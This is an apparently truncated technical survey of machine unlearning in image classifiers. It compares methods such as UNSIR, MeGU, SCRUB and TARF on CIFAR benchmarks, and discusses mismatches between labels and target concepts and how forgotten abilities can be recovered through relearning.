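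The two objections are easier to tell apart in the small example, where one step on the noise changed the dinosaur row directly. If training had instead weakened the features that reach the head and left the row as it was, the map would still be there, and restoring the features would make the network predict "dinosaur" again. We would have to measure a real network to know whether UNSIR leaves the map in place.

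The two papers also describe UNSIR differently, which complicates the comparison. Tarun and colleagues add the noise to the training data as separate examples of the forgotten class. The formula in Wang and colleagues' paper instead adds the noise to each retained image and keeps that image's label. If their experiments followed this formula, they tested a version of UNSIR that never trains the network to call the noise a dinosaur, which is the step that causes the damage in the example.

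### How MeGU chooses new labels and noise

MeGU gives each picture a new label, adds noise to the picture, and fine-tunes the network on the result. It chooses the labels using class similarities estimated by a separate model that accepts both images and text. For ten sample pictures of each class, MeGU asks this model whether the picture shows each of the classes and records the probability of the answer "True". On CIFAR-100 that takes 100,000 questions (1,000 pictures × 100 labels), but the company can reuse the answers for every later request. MeGU averages the ten probabilities for each pair of classes and rescales the averages to form a table, T, in which each class's similarities add up to 1.

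It then combines the table with the original network's own output for the picture:

R = T · p

Here p lists the probabilities that the network gives to each class, with the forgotten class set to zero. Suppose the network gives a dinosaur picture 0.06 for "lizard", 0.03 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "rocket", and the rest to "dinosaur". If the similarity to "wolf" is 0.15 for lizards, 0.7 for wolves and 0.05 for rockets, the picture's score for "wolf" is

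0.15 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0305

MeGU ranks the classes by this score and takes the one about 30% of the way down the list, which is the third of CIFAR-10's ten classes and the thirtieth of CIFAR-100's hundred. Wang and colleagues explain that a label too similar to the original would leave the picture's features unchanged, while one too different might damage the network. They don't use the network's probabilities alone, because an overconfident network would give nearly all dinosaur pictures the same few labels.

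This choice does not fit well with the account of shared features. The method protects features that a picture shares with its substitute class, but if "wolf" is one of the classes most similar to "dinosaur", few dinosaur pictures will be labelled "wolf". The thirtieth most similar class may share far fewer features with a dinosaur picture than "wolf" does.

MeGU next makes two noise patterns, again with the network's weights fixed. The positive noise N⁺ is an image that the network confidently assigns to the substitute class, so it minimises L(f(N), substitute) + λ‖N‖. The negative noise N⁻ is made in the same way as UNSIR's and is as unlike a dinosaur as possible. MeGU adds a mixture of the two to the dinosaur picture:

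0.7 × N⁺ + 0.3 × N⁻

The noisy picture then gets the substitute label, and the network trains on these pictures and 10,000 images from the retain set. ResNet-18 makes three passes over this data. Wang and colleagues intend the positive noise to preserve the features the two classes share and attach them to the new label, while the negative noise suppresses the features of the old class.

MeGU's negative noise may not force large changes in the network. UNSIR labels its noise "dinosaur", which contradicts what the network has learned and so forces large changes. MeGU gives similar noise another class's label, but the network already classifies that noise as something other than a dinosaur. Training must then change the network mainly through the picture itself, which still shows a dinosaur but now has the wrong label.

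### Results for "rocket"

Wang and colleagues used the CIFAR-100 class "rocket" as one of their main tests. These are their results for ResNet-18, all in per cent:

| Network | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Membership-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.30 | 82.81 | 96.61 |
| Retrained without rockets | 76.19 | 0.00 | 8.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 65.43 | 0.00 | 10.04 |
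| UNSIR | 73.83 | 41.15 | 3.08 |
| Amnesiac | 73.59 | 0.00 | 28.62 |
| SSD | 75.86 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| MeGU | 75.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After unlearning with UNSIR, the model still recognised two in five rocket images. After MeGU, it recognised none, and its accuracy on the other classes fell by only about half a percentage point. SSD, which dampens the weights most important to the forgotten data, matched MeGU on forget accuracy and did slightly better on retain accuracy. Because SSD uses no substitute labels or noise, these results give little reason to attribute MeGU's success to its handling of shared features.

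MeGU's membership score of zero is further from the retrained model's 8.06 than UNSIR's 3.08 is. Tang and colleagues treat a score far below the retrained model's as a sign of too much unlearning. If the score is a percentage of the 500 rocket pictures in the training set, the attack identifies about 40 of them as training data even for the retrained network, which was not trained on any of them.

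UNSIR also performed worst on rockets in this network. It left 8.07% forget accuracy for mushrooms and 0% for the five other classes tested, including dinosaurs and wolves. On a vision transformer, its forget accuracy was lower for rockets (24.57%) but much higher for mushrooms (56.25%). A map that sometimes persists could explain the uneven results, but so could a learning rate or number of passes that suits some classes better than others.

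For "dinosaur", the evidence supports the first objection better than the second. UNSIR forgot the class completely but reduced retain accuracy from 76.39% to 71.63%, while MeGU raised it slightly to 76.55%. We would expect this drop if UNSIR damages features that other classes need. UNSIR's high learning rate could also have caused it, since plain fine-tuning, which uses no noise, reduced retain accuracy even more in the same experiment.

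These averages don't show what happened to wolves, because retain accuracy covers 99 classes. If the network had stopped recognising wolves altogether, the average would have fallen by only about 0.8 points, which a small improvement in other classes could hide. Testing the example would require measuring accuracy separately for wolves, lizards and crocodiles after removing dinosaurs.

Wang and colleagues also tested MeGU with parts removed. With the substitute labels but no noise, forget accuracy on rockets fell to 3.32% and retain accuracy was 75.46%. Adding the noise brought forget accuracy to zero and raised retain accuracy by 0.29 points. The relabelling therefore accounted for most of the forgetting, and the noise, which is meant to separate shared features from unique ones, made only a small difference. With noise but random labels, forget accuracy was 56.51%. Amnesiac also uses random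 labels but reached zero, so the training settings may explain part of the gap.

### Testing whether the map is gone

None of these numbers measures the map from features to concept. Forget accuracy can fall to zero with every feature intact, as the bias edit showed. Tang and colleagues found that masking the scores of the forgotten classes in an otherwise unchanged network matched retraining on both accuracy and membership inference.

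Wang and colleagues make one comparison beyond these scores. After making a network forget CIFAR-10's bird class, they plotted its predictions for the test images in two dimensions. The bird images were scattered among the groups of several other classes, much as they were in the retrained model. But a two-dimensional plot discards most of the original information, so bird images that seem mixed with other classes could still be easy to separate in the full feature vector.

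A more direct test would swap heads between the original network, with features φ_old and head W_old, and the unlearned network, with features φ_new and head W_new. Applying W_old to φ_new shows whether the old head still works on the new features. To test whether the new head still outputs "dinosaur" when the features contain evidence of one, we can apply W_new to φ_old.

Exchanging heads between the original network and the edited one gives different results for different kinds of forgetting. After a bias edit, the original head would recognise dinosaurs from the edited network's features, but the edited head wouldn't recognise them from the original features. If UNSIR damages the features and leaves the map from features to classes alone, as Wang and colleagues suspect, the original head should fail with UNSIR's features, and UNSIR's head should succeed with the original features. If MeGU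 removes the map, its head should fail with the original features. Since part of the map may lie before the head, researchers would have to repeat the exchange at several layers.

Jang and colleagues came close to this when they fed amplified evidence of birds from an original transformer into an unlearned one. When the unlearning method was random labelling or SCRUB, the later layers still turned that evidence into the answer "bird". It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a map can remain after forgetting, at least for those methods. The result is also evidence against assuming that changing labels removes the map, because random labelling changes labels too. MeGU chooses its labels more carefully, but it still trains the network only to give a different answer.

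### Whether features come in separate pieces

The definition of shared and unique features treats each feature as a separate item that a class either has or lacks. Recent work on language models gives this some support, because it suggests that neurons, each a single number in a layer's output, mix unrelated concepts less often than many researchers had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers give as sparse a set of features as sparse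 autoencoders do.

If the same holds for image classifiers, researchers could list the neurons that respond to dinosaurs and those that respond to wolves, then check which neurons are on both lists instead of assuming that some are. But a neuron that detects a single feature can still respond more strongly to one class than another. A neuron that detects legs might have an average activation of 0.9 for wolves and 0.5 for dinosaurs, because dinosaurs are often pictured from the neck up. Whether it belongs to P_dinosaur then depends on the activation threshold researchers choose.

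A feature may also take more than one number to describe. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes vision models in which "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with separate places for the ears and the face. An interview is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but this one is consistent with the layer-by-layer measurements. An overlap of 0.5 puts a tree direction at 60 degrees to the space of the retained classes. A quarter of its squared length lies inside that space, so neither "shared" nor "unique" describes it well.

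The sets explain why MeGU might work, but the algorithm doesn't use them. It never computes P_dinosaur or its intersection with another class, and it mixes the two noises in the same proportion for every picture. Its table of similarities records how much whole classes resemble each other.

Other methods measure the sharing and use the result. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2024) estimates one space for the retained classes and another for the forgotten class at each layer, and then computes the information they share. Tang and colleagues let the size of the edit depend on the overlap. In the exact solution to their objective, the share of a direction that the edit removes, before an overall scaling, is

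1 / (1 + γ + λσ²)

where σ is the direction's overlap with the retained classes, and γ and λ are settings. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 5, the share is 0.67 for a direction with no overlap, 0.36 for an overlap of 0.5, and 0.15 for a direction that the classes share completely. Even with this finer control, a linear probe could still recover the forgotten classes from the network's features, as it could after every other approximate method they tested.

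## When the class label and the concept do not match

"Dinosaur" is a label in CIFAR-100, so a request to forget dinosaurs specifies a definite set of images. Other requests don't match a network's labels. A company might want its classifier to forget golden retrievers when the nearest label is "dog", or to forget people when the labels are "boy", "girl", "man" and so on. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how unlearning methods perform in such cases.

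Their main example is the CIFAR-100 superclass "people", which contains the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Someone gives the company the images labelled "boy" and "girl" and asks it to make its network forget what they show. The person may object to those two classes or to people in general, and the company can't tell which from the images.

### Three label domains

A label domain is a set of labels that divides up the images. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the domain of the supplied examples (L_D), the domain of the network's outputs (L_M) and the domain of the target concept (L_T). They write L₁ ≺ L₂ when every label in L₁ falls under some label in L₂ but not the other way round, as "boy" falls under "people". They assume that the supplied examples always belong to the target concept, and study four cases:

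| Case | Domains | Network's labels | Concept to forget | Retrained model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | L_D = L_M = L_T | 100 classes | Boys and girls | 49,000 images, everything except boys and girls |
| Target mismatch | L_D = L_M ≺ L_T | 100 classes | All people | 47,500 images, none of people |
| Model mismatch | L_D = L_T ≺ L_M | 20 superclasses | Boys and girls | 49,000 images, including babies, men and women labelled "people" |
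| Data mismatch | L_D ≺ L_M = L_T | 20 superclasses | All people | 47,500 images, none of people |

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the person supplies the same 1,000 images in every case. The retrained model is trained without any images of the target concept, including those the person did not supply. When the target is "people", this means also excluding 1,500 images of babies, men and women. Zhu and colleagues call these "false retaining data", because any method that relies only on which images the person supplied would treat them as part of the retain set.

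In model mismatch, those 1,500 images stay in the training set, and the retrained model learns "people" from them. It then recognises most boys and girls as people, although it trained on no images of them. In the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, the retrained model labelled 88.22% of the deleted images "people". As with the photographer's airplanes, a successful method should leave forget accuracy high.

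### One result, two verdicts

Gradient ascent works on the supplied images, and fine-tuning works on all the others. Neither uses the target concept, so given the same network and the same 1,000 images, each method does the same thing whichever concept the person had in mind. The choice of concept changes only the retrained model used for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues summarise the comparison in one number:

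gap = ¼ × Σ |unlearned network's score − retrained model's score|

The sum covers accuracy on the target concept, the retain set and test images, plus the result of a membership-inference attack. Papernotes, a website that summarises papers, reports these CIFAR-100 gaps from the 2026 version. TARF is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

| Case | Gradient ascent | SalUn | SCRUB | TARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
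| All matched | 3.01 | 9.10 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Target mismatch | 8.86 | 27.35 | 29.90 | 0.21 |
| Model mismatch | 39.68 | 25.15 | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Data mismatch | 2.43 | 36.89 | 45.54 | 1.17 |

SCRUB's result is almost indistinguishable from retraining if the person requesting the forgetting meant boys and girls, but very different if they meant people. SCRUB preserves the network's old outputs on every image outside the forget set, including those of babies, men and women. This is right in the all-matched and model-mismatch cases and wrong in the other two.

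The 2024 preprint gives the accuracies behind the gaps for gradient ascent, which did not change between versions. In the 100-class network, the method cut accuracy on boys and girls to 1.33%, but accuracy on all people was still 21.38%. If both figures describe the same network, accuracy on babies, men and women must have been about

(5 × 21.38 − 2 × 1.33) / 3 ≈ 35%

That is too little forgetting if the goal was to forget people, but if the goal was to forget only boys and girls, it is serious damage to three classes the network should have kept. The all-matched gap of 3.01 barely reflects this damage because the three classes make up only 3% of the retain set.

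Fine-tuning has the opposite fault. According to the preprint, it reduced accuracy on boys and girls to 0.67%, but accuracy on all people was still 58.18%, which implies about 96% on babies, men and women. This was almost inevitable, because fine-tuning kept training the network on 1,500 correctly labelled images of those three groups.

In the superclass network, gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 6.78% on boys and girls and 6.00% on all people, so it must have destroyed the network's ability to label people in general. That is nearly right if the target is all people, and the gap of 2.43 is even smaller than in the all-matched case. But the network has forgotten far too much if the target is only boys and girls, because the retrained model still classifies 88.22% of them correctly.

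In model mismatch, fine-tuning came fairly close to retraining, with 92.67% accuracy on boys and girls and a gap of 4.58. But this case requires little change to the network's predictions, so a method that does very little can score well. In data mismatch, where the retrained model never predicts "people", fine-tuning left accuracy on people at 82.62%.

### Representation gravity

Raising the loss on boys also affects men because the network gives them similar feature vectors. Suppose a superclass network gives a boy the vector (3, 1), a man (3, 0) and a rocket (0, 3). One step of gradient ascent on the boy subtracts a tenth of the boy's vector from the "people" row of the head. The scores for "people" then fall by

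boy: 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 1.0

man: 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 0) = 0.9

rocket: 0.1 × (3 × 0 + 1 × 3) = 0.3

The man loses nearly as much score as the boy. The rocket loses some too, but its correct answer is "vehicles 2", so the change does no harm. In a 100-class network, "man" has its own row, and lowering the "boy" row doesn't directly reduce a man's score for "man", so most of the damage must come through changes in the earlier layers. This fits the milder drop in that network, to about 35% instead of 6%.

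Zhu and colleagues call the effect "representation gravity". They measure it for an image x with label y by running gradient ascent on the supplied images for a short time t and recording how much the loss on x changes:

I(x, y) = |ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − ℓ(f_θₜ(x), y)|

Here ℓ is the loss, θ is the original weights, and θₜ is the weights after the ascent. A picture of a man whose loss rises from 0.1 to 2.3 has a gravity of 2.2, while a picture of a rocket whose loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 has a gravity of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far each group's feature vectors lay from the centre of the supplied images' vectors. Closer groups changed more like the supplied images during the ascent.

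The 2026 version adds a theorem. Let s₁ be the supplied images and s₂ another group, with average losses L₁ and L₂. After one ascent step of size η on s₁, the difference between the two losses is at most

(L₁ − L₂) + η · λ · C · E[d(x₁, x₂)] · ‖∇L₁‖ + O(η²)

Here d is the distance between the feature vectors of two images, one from each group, and E averages it over such pairs. The constant λ reflects how strongly the features respond to changes in the weights, C reflects how strongly the loss responds to changes in the features, and ∇L₁ is the gradient of the loss on s₁. The last term is negligible for small steps. If the two losses start out about equal and the groups lie close together, the loss on s₁ can't rise far above the loss on s₂ in one step.

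TARF uses this relation in reverse, inferring that an image is close to the supplied ones if its loss changes a lot. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only sets an upper limit on the difference, so distant images may change a lot too. If the ascent runs long enough to wreck the network, the loss will rise on all images. Measuring gravity early reduces this risk, and in the experiments the other classes of people did lose much more accuracy than unrelated classes.

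### How TARF works

TARF (target-aware forgetting) combines gradient ascent on the supplied images with ordinary training on selected images from the rest:

loss = −k(t) × (average loss on the supplied images) + average of τ × (loss on each remaining image)

The weight k(t) controls the strength of the ascent, and the switch τ is either 0 or 1 for each remaining image. Changing both over time produces three phases.

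During target identification, τ is at first 0 for every image, so the network is trained only by gradient ascent on boys and girls. The program then computes the gravity of the remaining images. In the main experiments of the 2024 preprint, the program selected whole classes instead of single images. Babies, men and women should rank near the top.

**Target separation.** The program now sets τ to 1 for images whose gravity is below a threshold β and starts ordinary training on them while the gradient ascent continues. If people are the target, babies, men and women keep τ = 0 and are left out of training. In the preprint's experiments, leaving these extra classes out harmed the retain set less than applying gradient ascent to them. If only boys and girls are the target, the network trains on babies, men and women as "people" while the ascent pushes boys and girls away from that label. Training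 in these opposite directions separates feature vectors that used to lie together.

**Retraining approximation.** The strength of the ascent falls steadily according to

k(t) = k × (T − t − t₀) / T

until it reaches zero, where T is the total number of passes through the data. With T = 10 and t₀ = 2, it starts at 0.8k and reaches zero after eight passes. From then on, the network only trains on the images it should keep. Without this phase, separation goes too far in model mismatch, and the difference in accuracy between the kept and forgotten parts of the superclass becomes larger than in the retrained model.

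TARF's gaps on CIFAR-100 were all below 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 0.96 to 2.90, while gradient ascent's reached 45.68. SCRUB was slightly better than TARF in the all-matched case on CIFAR-100 and not far behind in model mismatch. A finer test of model mismatch scored the superclass's forgotten and kept classes separately, so that averaging could not hide damage to the baby, man and woman classes. The gap was then 1.36 for TARF, 2.65 for SCRUB and 47.38 for gradient ascent.

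These figures are good evidence that TARF imitates retraining, but all four scores in the gap depend on the network's outputs, so a linear probe might still pick out people.

TARF also needs information that a real request may not include. For target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues assume that it is given the number of remaining classes that belong to the target concept. It also needs information about the request to set β, because gravity can show which images the network treats like the supplied ones but not which of them the person wants removed. With the superclass network, for example, data mismatch and model mismatch start from the same network and the same 1,000 supplied images, so babies, men and women have the same gravity in both. Yet TARF must remove them in data mismatch and keep them in model mismatch.

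### Rockets and seas

Wang and colleagues also tested model mismatch, which they called "sub-class unlearning". They trained networks on CIFAR-20, the CIFAR-100 images labeled only with their 20 superclasses, and then removed one of the original 100 classes. Rockets belong to the superclass "vehicles 2", along with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and seas belong to "natural scenes", along with clouds, forests, mountains and plains. Forget accuracy here is the share of deleted images that the network assigns to the right superclass.

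A ResNet-18 retrained without rockets recognised 1.39% of them as "vehicles 2". Retrained without seas, it recognised 77.34% of them as "natural scenes". Six other classes fell between these extremes, one of them (lamp) from *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024):

| Deleted class | Other classes in its superclass | Original (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
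| Sea | Cloud, forest, mountain, plain | 97.66 | 77.34 |
| Beetle | Bee, butterfly, caterpillar, cockroach | 82.64 | 67.71 |
| Skyscraper | Bridge, castle, house, road | 90.36 | 67.53 |
| Whale | Beaver, dolphin, otter, seal | 77.08 | 67.27 |
| Snail | Crab, lobster, spider, worm | 69.88 | 37.59 |
| Lamp | Clock, keyboard, telephone, television | 74.22 | 11.31 |
| Fox | Porcupine, possum, raccoon, skunk | 72.40 | 6.08 |
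| Rocket | Lawn mower, streetcar, tank, tractor | 81.51 | 1.39 |

The likely explanation is that a picture of the sea has a horizon and a lot of sky, like many pictures of plains and clouds, so the network can learn most of what it needs from them, whereas a rocket looks nothing like a tractor. With the 100 original labels, the scores don't show this difference, because retraining without either class gives a forget accuracy of exactly zero. Retraining removes the same 500 images under both sets of labels, but only the network trained on superclasses still has a correct label to give a sea image.

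A method that simply aims for zero forget accuracy will therefore look good on rockets and bad on seas. Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) show this, again as the percentage of deleted images assigned to the right superclass:

| Network | Rocket, ResNet-18 | Sea, ResNet-18 | Rocket, ViT | Sea, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.39 | 77.34 | 2.83 | 74.22 |
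| Fine-tuned | 15.36 | 76.14 | 5.12 | 81.68 |
| UNSIR | 60.85 | 95.49 | 66.75 | 89.15 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 35.76 | 0.78 | 17.97 |
| SSD | 5.90 | 86.02 | 22.83 | 97.66 |
| MeGU | 4.51 | 84.38 | 1.10 | 12.76 |

Amnesiac nearly matches retraining on rockets but differs from it by more than 40 points on seas. MeGU is within about seven points of retraining in three of the four columns. In the fourth, seas in the vision transformer, it is more than 60 points below retraining, so the network now misclassifies many pictures that it should still recognise as natural scenes.

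Wang and colleagues still present this last case as a strength because MeGU's membership-attack score there is only 0.20. As with the randomly chosen images, MeGU should match the retrained model's score, which is 41.43 here.

### Where the concept ends

The people who compiled CIFAR-100 grouped foxes with skunks and raccoons as "medium-sized mammals" and wolves with lions and bears as "large carnivores". A network that has never seen a fox may well take one for a wolf, which would count as a mistake under these labels and could explain the 6.08%. Wang and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the network gave. If the compilers had instead created a superclass for dogs and their relatives, the same answer would be correct, and forget accuracy after retraining would probably be much higher, even with the same pictures deleted.

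"Vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" are an even clearer example, since you can't tell from their names how they differ. The division is useful for sorting images into groups of equal size, but nobody asking a company to forget vehicles would think to divide them that way.

The supplied examples are ambiguous in the same way. A thousand pictures of boys and girls could stand for just those two classes, for people, or for children, in which case the network should forget babies but keep adults. Specifying that one more class belongs to the target sets how much TARF removes, but doesn't identify the concept the user has in mind. TARF will add the class with the highest gravity, which might be "baby" but will be "man" if the network places boys closer to men.

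CIFAR-100 also doesn't have a label for every boundary someone might care about. "Boy" and "man" divide people by age, and a photograph of a seventeen-year-old could plausibly go in either class. Bogen and colleagues' example of people in Spiderman costumes raises the same difficulty. A retrained model can't settle such cases, because somebody has to decide which pictures to leave out before the retraining starts.

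When a photographer withdraws a list of pictures, the list defines what the network must forget. An operator who wants a network to forget a concept has to decide what the concept includes and which answers would count as remembering it. Suppose a network with the 20 superclass labels must forget the sea. If the operator wants it to lose whatever it learned from the sea images, then calling 77% of them "natural scenes" is correct. If the operator wants it to stop recognising the sea as any kind of landscape, the retrained model fails too, and making the network match that model more closely won't help.

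## Whether the class comes back after further training

Networks can also forget classes unintentionally. If a network learns to tell five CIFAR-10 classes apart and then trains only on the other five, its accuracy on the first five usually falls sharply, because the new training changes weights that the old classes depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and try to prevent it in continual learning, whereas in unlearning the drop in accuracy is the goal. In both cases, the feature vectors may remain almost as useful for recognizing the forgotten classes as before, and a little further training can then restore the accuracy.

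In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) point out that a network can lose all its accuracy on an old task just because its features have changed order. Suppose the feature vector has two entries, and the head scores airplanes by the first and birds by the second. An airplane with features (3, 0) gets 3 for "airplane" and 0 for "bird". If later training swaps the two entries, the same picture has features (0, 3) and is classified as a bird. Every prediction is now wrong, but swapping the two rows of the head would correct them all.

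To separate such cases from a real loss, they measure how much a linear probe's accuracy falls:

representation forgetting = probe accuracy before the new task − probe accuracy after it

Researchers can train one probe on the network's features from before the further training and another on its features from after, using data from the old task for both. In one experiment, a ResNet scored about 85% on its first five CIFAR-10 classes. After it trained on the other five, its accuracy on the first five fell to 63.64%, but a probe trained on its new features reached 80.10%, compared with 85.82% for a probe on the old features. Ramasesh and colleagues had measured a CKA similarity of only 0.22 between the old and new features of the last block in the same setting, so the features had changed a great deal without losing much that a probe could use.

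The difference was larger over a sequence of ten tasks, each with ten CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% by the end, while a probe still scored 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide hardly changed its final accuracy (21.2%) but raised the probe's to 70.5%. Judging by accuracy alone, one would conclude that the wider network forgets just as much.

Some of that 64.8% may come from training on the nine later tasks instead of the first. In an online version of the experiment, where the network sees each batch once, it scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it, and a probe scored 39.8% on that task after all ten. The network had probably learned features from the later classes that helped with the earlier ones. Davari and colleagues did not compare these networks with one that skipped the first task, so their probes can't distinguish what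 the network retained from what it learned afterwards.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) repeats the warning about accuracy but recommends CKA over probes for networks that train without labels. Davari and colleagues object to CKA because it can't distinguish a change that helps the old task from one that harms it.

### Training on the other nine classes

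An operator can deliberately use catastrophic forgetting to make a network lose a class, by continuing to train it on only the other classes. Gao and colleagues did this with each CIFAR-10 class in turn. The network's accuracy on the omitted class fell from 93.98% to 47.67%, but a linear probe still classified 89.71% of that class's images correctly. This was four points below the original network's probe score and 12 points above the score for networks retrained from scratch without the class. On CIFAR-100, the network's own accuracy on the omitted class fell from 74.40% to 53.20%, while the probe's fell from 75.00% to 73.80%.

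Training only the head on the retained classes, with every other layer frozen, lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.00%, even though the feature vectors couldn't change.

*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) explains why this kind of training forgets so little, using linear regression as a model. Take a model with two weights that predicts w · x. For an input x with target y, the gradient of the squared error is

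2(w · x − y)x

so each training step can only add or subtract a multiple of x. Suppose the weights are (2, 3), every retained input is (1, 0) and every forgotten input is (0, 1). Training on retained inputs can change the 2 but never the 3, so the model still predicts 3 for a forgotten input. A model trained from zero on the retained inputs would predict 0. And if the original model already fits the retained data, the error is zero and nothing changes at all.

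Real pictures share features, so training on birds changes some of the weights that airplanes depend on. But the parts of the airplane representation that no retained class uses would be left unchanged, like the 3. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would slowly shrink the 3. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds a similar limit for random labelling followed by training on the retain set. In its linear analysis, the second stage can restore agreement with a retrained model on the retained data, but not on new inputs close to the forgotten ones.

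### An old ability under a wrapper

The idea that further training hides an ability without removing it owes much to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They studied small transformers whose abilities they could specify exactly. They built some with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They defined a network as having an ability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answers over a stated range of inputs, whatever the network itself outputs.

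In one task, the network first learned to count the a's in a string and then trained further to count the b's. In some versions, every string in the second stage had exactly one more b than a. A network can then get every answer right by counting the a's, as before, and adding 1. Given a string with four a's and nine b's, that network would answer 5.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the network now computes g(f(x)), with f still intact. They looked for it in several ways:

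- They set chosen neurons to zero. Removing between 5 and 15 of them was enough to make the network count a's again, and its performance on b's fell at the same time.
- They trained a linear probe on each layer, which could usually still read off the number of a's.
- They looked at which letters the Tracr transformers attended to. After further training at a low learning rate, it was still the a's.

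The search selected neurons to remove by how much each removal helped with counting a's, so it used the right answers. But it could only delete neurons, and deleting 15 of them is unlikely to create a counter that wasn't already there.

The final test, called reverse fine-tuning, retrains the network on its original task. If an ability returns much sooner than another network learns it, the second stage of training probably didn't destroy it. The comparison network had first learned to count b's and was then trained to count a's, the ability being tested.

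They write in their abstract that abilities revive "after only a few gradient steps". In the counting task, revival took between 100 and 1,000 steps if the network had seen plenty of b's in its first stage of training and so already had some ability to count them. It took about 3,000 steps if the network had seen very few. The comparison network needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The pruning result, which is the clearest evidence for a wrapper, comes from the networks that had seen few b's, not from those that revived fastest.

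A test with more realistic text includes a better control. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then trained them not to write twists. One of their procedures cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never trained on twists. They then trained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% or 44%, depending on the learning rate, for the models originally trained on twists, and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% or 81% for those models and 44% for the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

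Almost all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once written such stories, and never fell as low in the controls.

But Jain and colleagues also found that the higher learning rate sometimes damaged the old ability, especially if it was of little use for the new task, and that it changed what the Tracr transformers attended to when the two letter counts were unrelated. Whether an ability persists therefore depends on how gently the network is trained afterwards. Many unlearning methods are designed to be gentle because their users want to preserve the network's other abilities.

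### Pictures that return without being shown

Jain and colleagues brought an ability back by training on the task it was for, but bringing back what an image classifier has forgotten may not require training on the forgotten examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They then trained it for ten passes on the retain set alone, at a tenth of the original learning rate.

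The 500 airplanes to be forgotten were the most unusual ones, because networks label ordinary airplanes correctly without having trained on them. A network retrained without the 500 got slightly under half of them right, and further training on the retain set left that figure almost unchanged. The unlearning methods SCRUB and random labelling lowered the original network's accuracy on the 500 to about the same level. After further training on the retain set, which contained none of the 500, the networks produced by these methods got nearly all of them right.

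Because the retrained network had the same extra training and didn't improve, the other 4,500 airplanes can't have taught the networks to recognise the unusual ones. The recovered ability must have been left over from the original training. The effect was just as strong for 500 unusual pictures drawn from all ten classes. It was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test images, so returning to the original training data matters too.

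Siddiqui and colleagues looked for an explanation in how far each unlearning method had moved the network's weights. If a method moves them only a short distance, training on the retain set may lead back to the original weights, which fit that set very well. They measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and found that the methods that had moved the weights least were generally the easiest to reverse.

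They also checked what lies between the two networks by mixing their weights:

w(α) = (1 − α) · original weights + α · unlearned weights

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes gradually from one network into the other. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original network and the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was no such barrier between the original network and SCRUB's. Distance predicted the results better than barriers did, since a method designed to create a barrier without moving the weights far was only moderately resistant to the class coming back.

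This suggests a simple defence, which is to move the weights further. One of their methods adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. With about 11 million weights, the noise moves the network a distance of about

0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66

before the repair starts. This method and another that directly maximises the distance resisted relearning much better than the older ones, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

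However, moving the weights far from their old values doesn't in itself make a network forget. Reordering the 512 entries of the feature vector, and the head's weights to match, can move the weights a long way, but the network gives the same answers as before and would relearn at the same speed. Distance is still useful for comparing these particular methods because none of them inflates it this way.

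Changing the features isn't enough to prevent relearning either. Circuit Breakers, a method first developed for language models, trains the network so that the features of the forgotten pictures point away from their original directions, and it was among the easiest methods to reverse. In language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content can return after training on harmless text.

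The attack would probably work less well on a whole class. Siddiqui and colleagues' retain set still contained 4,500 correctly labeled airplanes. If it contained none, each training step would lower the airplane bias a little more, as it does in retraining. Recovering a whole class usually requires some new examples of it.

### Five airplanes and a stopwatch

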